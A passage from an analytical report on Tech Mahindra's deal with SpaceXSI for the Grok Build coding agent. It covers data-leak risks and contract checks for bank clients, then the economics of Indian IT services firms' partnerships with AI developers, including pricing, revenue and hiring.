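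The uploads that cereblab found would have sent this password to SpaceXSI along with the rest of the history. Even without them, the agent could find and send it during ordinary work, without anyone breaking a rule. For example, an agent might look through old changes to learn why the savings program cuts off fractions of a cent. According to *Enterprise Deployments*, Grok Build runs the usual commands for reading a project's history without asking permission. If the results include the old settings file, Grok Build sends the password to SpaceXSI as part of the model's context.

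Zero data retention would limit the damage, because SpaceXSI would have to delete the password within an hour. But if the engineer used a personal login, SpaceXSI's consumer terms would apply instead of zero data retention, and the bank might never find out.

The password would also keep working after SpaceXSI deleted its copy, so the bank would still need to change it. Organizations do not always change exposed credentials promptly. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes an xAI employee who left an access key in a public repository. A security company alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, and the key still worked on 30 April.

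The bank would be safer if it searched the history for passwords and changed any it found before anyone started Grok Build. It could also give the engineers a copy of the current files without the history. That would keep old passwords away from the agent, but it would remove a record that might explain why the program works as it does, which could be a loss for a modernization project.

If the bank wants to keep the history, it can block the commands that read it, though another command might still reach the same information. According to the guide, a company can also restrict logins to a chosen team and turn on a sandbox that limits which folders the agent can read. The sandbox is off by default.

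In the traffic that cereblab kept, the July uploads sent repositories to the same server address that Grok Build needs for its ordinary requests to the model, so a firewall that allowed only the required addresses would have let the uploads through. To catch them, the bank would have needed a system that decrypts the traffic and checks what each request contains, which is essentially how cereblab found them.

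### Terms and checks for a client

A client could get most of the answers it needs from two contracts and one technical test. The table compares these sources with what Tech Mahindra and SpaceXSI have disclosed.

| Question | Contract term or technical check | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account will the engineers use? | Name the account holder and block other logins | The partners have not said |
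| What leaves the machine? | Record the traffic from a project with marked test files, and repeat after each update | The partners have published no test results |
| What does SpaceXSI store? | Require zero data retention and check the setting in every response | SpaceXSI publishes its general terms, but the partners have not said whether their projects will use zero data retention |
| Does SpaceXSI train on the code? | Ban training without an exception for user settings | SpaceXSI's standard ban includes that exception |
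| Which other companies receive the code? | List the permitted models and SpaceXSI's suppliers | SpaceXSI publishes a list of suppliers that handle personal data, but the partners have not named the models they will use |
| When will the client hear about a breach? | Set a deadline for Tech Mahindra to pass on SpaceXSI's warning | SpaceXSI aims to notify its customer within 48 hours of discovering a breach of personal data; Tech Mahindra has given no deadline |
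| Who pays for a leak? | State each company's liability | SpaceXSI excludes liability for outside engineering work; Tech Mahindra's terms are not public |

SpaceXSI's published terms cover some of these questions for an ordinary customer, but Tech Mahindra may have negotiated different ones. The 48-hour deadline shows why the client needs terms with both companies. If Tech Mahindra holds the account, SpaceXSI warns Tech Mahindra of a breach, and the bank learns of it only when Tech Mahindra passes the warning on.

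The bank can do the traffic test without either partner's cooperation, using only a copy of Grok Build and a project of invented files, so no real code is at risk. A clean result would apply only to that version and those settings, but the bank would know what Grok Build sends before giving it the savings program.

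## Why Indian IT services companies sign deals with AI developers

A client that accepts the security terms still has to agree on a price with its IT services company, and a coding agent complicates that negotiation. If Grok Build let an engineer finish a five-day job in four days, the contract would largely determine whether the client or the company gained the value of the saved day.

A client with a time-and-materials contract pays for the hours worked, while one with a fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum for the result, however many hours it takes. Some newer contracts tie payment to a measured outcome, such as how quickly the IT company repairs faults. Time-and-materials contracts still dominated the Indian industry in November 2025, but AI was pushing it towards payment by outcome, according to Sandeep Gogia of the investment bank Equirus Capital, quoted in Lokmat Times' *AI projected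 to drive 20 pc of India's IT and tech companies'* (2025).

### How a faster tool changes profit

A hypothetical company has 100 engineers working for one client. It bills $50,000 a year for each engineer and spends $35,000 on each, so it makes a profit of $1.5 million a year. If a coding agent raises each engineer's output by 25%, 80 engineers can do the work of 100. The example assumes the tool costs $3,000 a year per engineer, which is more than the $1,200 a year for a Grok Build team seat ($100 a month), to allow for heavy use.

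| | Before the tool | Time and materials | Fixed price | Fixed price, cut by 9.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Client pays | $5.00 million | $4.00 million | $5.00 million | $4.54 million |
| Staff costs | $3.50 million | $2.80 million | $2.80 million | $2.80 million |
| Tool costs | None | $0.24 million | $0.24 million | $0.24 million |
| Profit | $1.50 million | $0.96 million | $1.96 million | $1.50 million |
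| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 24% | 39% | 33% |

The tool cuts staff costs by $700,000 and costs $240,000, for a net saving of $460,000. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays $1 million less, so the company's profit falls by $540,000. Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps the full $460,000 until the client asks for a discount. A price cut of about 9% would pass the saving to the client and return the company's profit to $1.5 million.

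These figures are correct only if the company finds other work for the 20 spare engineers or stops paying them. If they stay on the payroll with nothing to do, they cost $700,000 a year, and the fixed-price profit falls to $1.26 million, less than the company earned without the tool.

A company that bills by time also needs far more work to make up its loss. The cost of the tool reduces the profit on each engineer from $15,000 to $12,000. To make $1.5 million in profit, the company would have to bill for 125 engineers at the old rate, 45 more than this client needs. This helps explain why Tech Mahindra talks so much about new modernization work when it discusses AI.

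A company that refuses to use the tool could do worse. A competitor using it could offer the same work for $4.54 million and still make $1.5 million. A company that matched that price with 100 engineers and no tool would make only $1.04 million. Each company therefore has a reason to adopt coding agents, even if competition eventually passes most of the savings to clients.

The 25% is only an assumption, because the studies of modernization and developer speed found that savings vary widely between tasks. Prices are already under pressure. Financial Express' *IT Q2 Preview* cites the brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities, which says clients now ask for productivity concessions when they renew contracts and keep a larger share of the savings from AI. Wipro, another large Indian IT company, says its contracts run for two to two and a half years on average. If a company starts using an agent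 halfway through a fixed-price contract of that length, it might keep the savings for only about a year.

### The terms of five deals

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, announced a deal with OpenAI in February 2026 and another with Anthropic in June. Its competitor Infosys announced a deal with Anthropic in February, and HCLTech followed on 12 October, ten days before Tech Mahindra's announcement. All five deals, including Tech Mahindra's, involve plans for AI products aimed at particular industries, but they differ more in what the companies promised to provide.

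| Deal | Staff access | Training | Dedicated unit | Infrastructure | Joint selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS–OpenAI | ChatGPT for "several thousand" or "hundreds of thousands" of staff; Codex for programmers | OpenAI certifications | None announced | 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, possibly 1 gigawatt later | Yes |
| Infosys–Anthropic | Developers use Claude Code, no number given | None announced | A centre that starts with telecommunications | None announced | Joint work for clients, no stated sales plan |
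| TCS–Anthropic | Claude for 50,000 staff | Claude courses and certification | A business unit | None announced | Yes |
| HCLTech–Anthropic | No number given | Training for clients' staff | A business unit and a centre | Test environments for clients | Products for clients, no stated joint sales plan |
| Tech Mahindra–SpaceXSI | No number given | "Enablement programmes" | None announced | None announced | Yes |

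The agreement between TCS and OpenAI is the broadest, partly because OpenAI is also a TCS customer. OpenAI will be the first to use data centres built by HyperVault, a TCS business (OpenAI, 2026). This gives TCS income that does not depend on the hours its engineers work.

Tata and OpenAI differ widely on how many employees will get ChatGPT. Tata Group (2026) promises it to several thousand employees, while OpenAI's announcement describes a rollout across the group over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands of TCS employees. Tata may have counted only the first users and OpenAI the eventual total, but neither company explains the gap, which could change the number of subscriptions roughly a hundredfold.

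TCS's deal with Anthropic has a clearer target. TCS says it will provide Claude to 50,000 employees in engineering, finance, legal, marketing and sales, and outsiders could later ask how many of them use it. TCS also says its new business unit will get early access to Claude models. Anthropic (2026) calls TCS "customer zero", meaning that TCS will use Claude in its own work first and apply what it learns to its work for clients.

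Anthropic (2026) says Infosys developers already use Claude Code. Infosys's deal with Anthropic includes help with modernizing legacy systems. Infosys says the work will begin in telecommunications, with a dedicated Anthropic centre. That puts Infosys in direct competition with Tech Mahindra, which gets a third of its revenue from communications companies.

HCLTech can also earn money from its deal through software as well as services, because it will build Claude into some of its own products, including the security products BigFix and AppScan (HCLTech, 2026). A software licence brings in the same amount however many hours the work takes, so the company can benefit from the agent's speed without first renegotiating a services contract. *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the two companies disclosed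 no financial terms.

Tech Mahindra's announcement, as Rediff reported it, is the least specific of the five. The contract may contain more detail, and some of the other companies' plans may never happen. Still, TCS's announcement gives a prospective client more to hold the company to.

### Tech Mahindra's other AI suppliers

Besides the agreements with Microsoft and Google that CNA mentioned, Tech Mahindra works with ServiceNow, whose software helps companies handle internal requests, such as an employee asking for a new laptop. These three suppliers' products only partly overlap with Grok Build. A bank might use Microsoft's cloud, track repairs in ServiceNow and have engineers rewrite its savings-account software with Grok Build, and Tech Mahindra could sell the bank services for all three products.

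Having several suppliers lets a services company choose a model for each task and switch if one becomes unavailable. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. A project that depended on either model would have had to wait or switch to another.

A choice of suppliers also helps in price negotiations. If Tech Mahindra could do a job equally well with Grok, Gemini or an open model, it could credibly ask each supplier for a discount. The brokerage Anand Rathi, cited in The Tribune's *Indian IT firms poised to benefit from enterprise AI adoption*, sees the best opportunities for companies that can select and deploy models from different developers.

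Using several suppliers duplicates work. Engineers have to learn each tool, security teams have to check each supplier's storage terms, and a method that works with one model has to be tested again with another. In the invented example, a second tool at the same price would cost another $240,000 a year and reduce the time-and-materials profit from $960,000 to $720,000. A company that spreads its spending may also get smaller discounts and less help from each supplier.

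Like TCS and Infosys, which both work with OpenAI and Anthropic, Tech Mahindra has several AI suppliers, but its partnership with SpaceXSI distinguishes it somewhat from its larger Indian competitors. It may get more attention from SpaceXSI, which has few large Indian partners, than it would from Anthropic as one of many companies selling Claude, though Coforge reduced that advantage by joining SpaceXSI's network two weeks later.

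### Whether AI developers need integrators

A systems integrator is an IT services company that makes products from different suppliers work together inside a client's organization. In August 2026 the Swiss bank UBS argued that the leading AI developers depend on such companies. UBS noted that OpenAI could not keep up with companies' demand for help adopting Codex and had turned to integrators, including TCS and Infosys, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI, Anthropic Lean On TCS & Infosys As Go-To Partners For Enterprise Rollouts*. UBS also noted that Anthropic holds a similar view and has said that a successful pilot is not yet a system a business can run on.

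Clients' difficulties with adopting AI support this argument. UBS found that clients mostly blamed slow adoption on unclear returns, unprepared data and weak governance, and seldom on the models. An integrator that has maintained a bank's systems for ten years knows where the data is and who has to approve a change. Anthropic gave much the same reason for expanding its partnership with Cognizant, another large IT services company.

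The Tribune reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, the companies that help it sell, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and much of the money may have gone to them, so the increase is weak evidence that integrators are benefiting.

The opposing argument is that AI developers are becoming integrators themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion from investors (OpenAI, 2026). The company sends forward-deployed engineers to clients. It started by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 such specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second company, Northslope (Dina, 2026).

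Anthropic announced its own venture a week before OpenAI, with the investment companies Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The Indian Express' *What OpenAI, Anthropic’s new enterprise AI services ventures mean for Indian IT* (2026) values the venture at $1.5 billion. The investors in both ventures own or back many businesses that could become clients. OpenAI says its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The developers can therefore reach some clients without an introduction from an IT services company.

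The developers want this work because they need steady income to pay for computing power and because their engineers can tie a client more closely to their products, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are doubling down on enterprise AI*. The article also reports that analysts worry IT companies could lose routine coding and maintenance to AI automation, and the more valuable deployment work to the developers.

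Supporters of the integrators can argue that the new ventures are small. By July the Deployment Company had hundreds of engineers and was still choosing its first clients, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, 赵's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's existing teams usually place one to five engineers with a client. If the new company had 500 engineers and placed five with each client, it could serve 100 clients at a time, while Tech Mahindra alone has 932 clients.

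Anthropic and OpenAI also continue to sign integrators, which suggests that neither expects to do without partners soon. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says its venture is for mid-sized companies and that integrators lead the work for the largest ones. Greiner's *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (2026) reports that OpenAI added IBM's consultants in August, three months after launching the Deployment Company.

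Others argue that a small team may be enough. *OpenAI, Anthropic move into services* (Rai, 2026) quotes the consultant Mahendra Dhillon, who says the new way of working leaves almost no room for the 180-person team that used to do the job. 赵 describes a team at the Spanish bank BBVA that had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer suggested a new design in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%.

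BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in the venture's success. The case also concerns one new tool, whereas replacing a bank's old savings program requires months of comparing the old and new programs and a careful switch-over. A better design would not remove most of that work. Small teams therefore threaten integrators more immediately in new AI projects than in the modernization work that Tech Mahindra wants to do with Grok Build.

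Experts cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Anthropic Take On India’s Tech Giants in High-Stakes AI Battle* (2026) expect AI developers to take the better-paid strategy and consulting work and Indian IT companies to carry out the large projects. That would keep Indian engineers busy, but it could leave their employers with the work on which clients push hardest for lower prices.

The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey have invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) suggests that they may want to understand OpenAI's plans better, or that they may be funding their own replacement. The investment company TPG, which leads the Deployment Company's investors, has also put $1 billion into TCS's HyperVault.

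SpaceXSI trains its partners' engineers and does not appear to have announced a services company like OpenAI's, so for now it is a less threatening supplier for Tech Mahindra. This may not last, since OpenAI also had integrators as partners before it launched its venture.

### Revenue, prices and hiring

Exchange rates make the sector's recent growth look much stronger than it was. The rupee was 8.4% weaker in July to September 2026 than a year earlier, which raised the rupee value of sales abroad. TCS's revenue rose 11.2% in rupees but only 2.8% without exchange-rate effects, according to Financial Express' *TCS growth recovery gradual as deal wins moderate*. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* contrasts Wipro's growth of 0.6% with Tech Mahindra's 15.6%, but only Wipro's figure excludes these effects. Without them, Tech Mahindra grew 7.2%.

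Large Indian IT companies together grew 3.5% in the six months to September, excluding exchange-rate effects, their best result in three years, according to Mint's *Indian IT’s growth revival remains elusive despite better Q2*. Part of the growth came from buying other companies. The bank BNP Paribas expects growth without acquisitions to be lower this financial year than last, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Infosys reduced its growth forecast for the year from 1.5–3% to 1–2%.

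Slow growth could result from AI reducing prices, but it could also result from clients' caution about spending and geopolitical uncertainty, which Mint also mentions. Revenue figures combine the effects of all these with any new work that AI brings in, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

Kotak estimates that AI reduces revenue by about 7% gross and 3.5% net, an effect the industry calls "AI deflation". If the net figure counts new AI work, as seems likely, a company with $100 million of revenue would lose $7 million on existing work and gain $3.5 million from new AI work. The estimate depends on what clients would have paid without AI, which nobody can observe. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the price of the same work before and after a contract renewal.

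The chief executives of Indian IT companies disagree on how much of the effect of AI deflation is still to come. In Mint's *Is the worst of AI deflation over?*, HCLTech's C Vijayakumar says the industry is in the "early phases", while K Krithivasan of TCS thinks nearly half of the impact has already happened. Tech Mahindra calls the concern "way overdone" and compares clients' demands to those that followed earlier improvements in working methods. HCLTech's warning is more notable because executives have an interest in reassuring investors.

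Wipro expects the pressure to ease within a few quarters because it has already renewed many of its contracts since clients began asking for AI savings. Keith Bachman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, however, expects clients to demand more as the models improve. In the invented example, a second 25% rise in output would reduce the team from 80 engineers to 64, and the company and its client would argue about price again at the next renewal.

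Revenue from AI services is growing quickly, but that does not show whether AI is increasing the companies' total revenue. TCS reports annualized AI revenue of $3.1 billion, about a tenth of its total. Mint's *TCS vs HCL Tech vs Tech Mahindra vs Wipro* (2026) reports that HCLTech earned $219 million from "advanced AI" in the quarter, 78% more than a year earlier. The two companies define AI revenue differently, and both figures can include work that replaced an older contract. Kotak found that Infosys's AI revenue had recently grown the fastest, but it expects the company's total revenue to grow more slowly than its competitors' this year.

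Profit margins are also hard to interpret. The companies followed by the brokerage Jefferies averaged an operating margin of 19.9%, slightly higher than in the previous quarter. Coding agents may have helped, but so did the weak rupee, because these companies earn much of their money in foreign currencies and pay many of their employees in rupees. A company can also increase its margin while its revenue falls.

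It is hard to tell from hiring figures whether AI is replacing engineers. BNP Paribas found that headcount rose slightly in the latest quarter. In Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown*, the industry adviser Ramkumar Ramamoorthy warns against reading this as a recovery, because companies usually hire graduates at this time of year. Jefferies also noticed that companies were using more subcontractors, who are not included in headcount.

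A single company can also distort these totals. *HCLTech emerges fastest growing IT company amid global headwinds* (Das, 2025) reported that India's six largest IT companies added 3,510 people in July to September 2025, compared with 19,767 a year earlier. Infosys alone added 8,203, and every company except TCS grew, so TCS must have shrunk by at least 4,693. The fall in hiring therefore came largely from layoffs at TCS, and the total does not show how many of those jobs AI had made unnecessary.

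Tech Mahindra grew faster than its large competitors in the latest quarter and hired more people. The brokerage Motilal Oswal expects further growth from large contracts it has already won, extra work from existing clients and demand for AI. The quarter ended three weeks before the SpaceXSI announcement, so Grok Build can have contributed little to those results.
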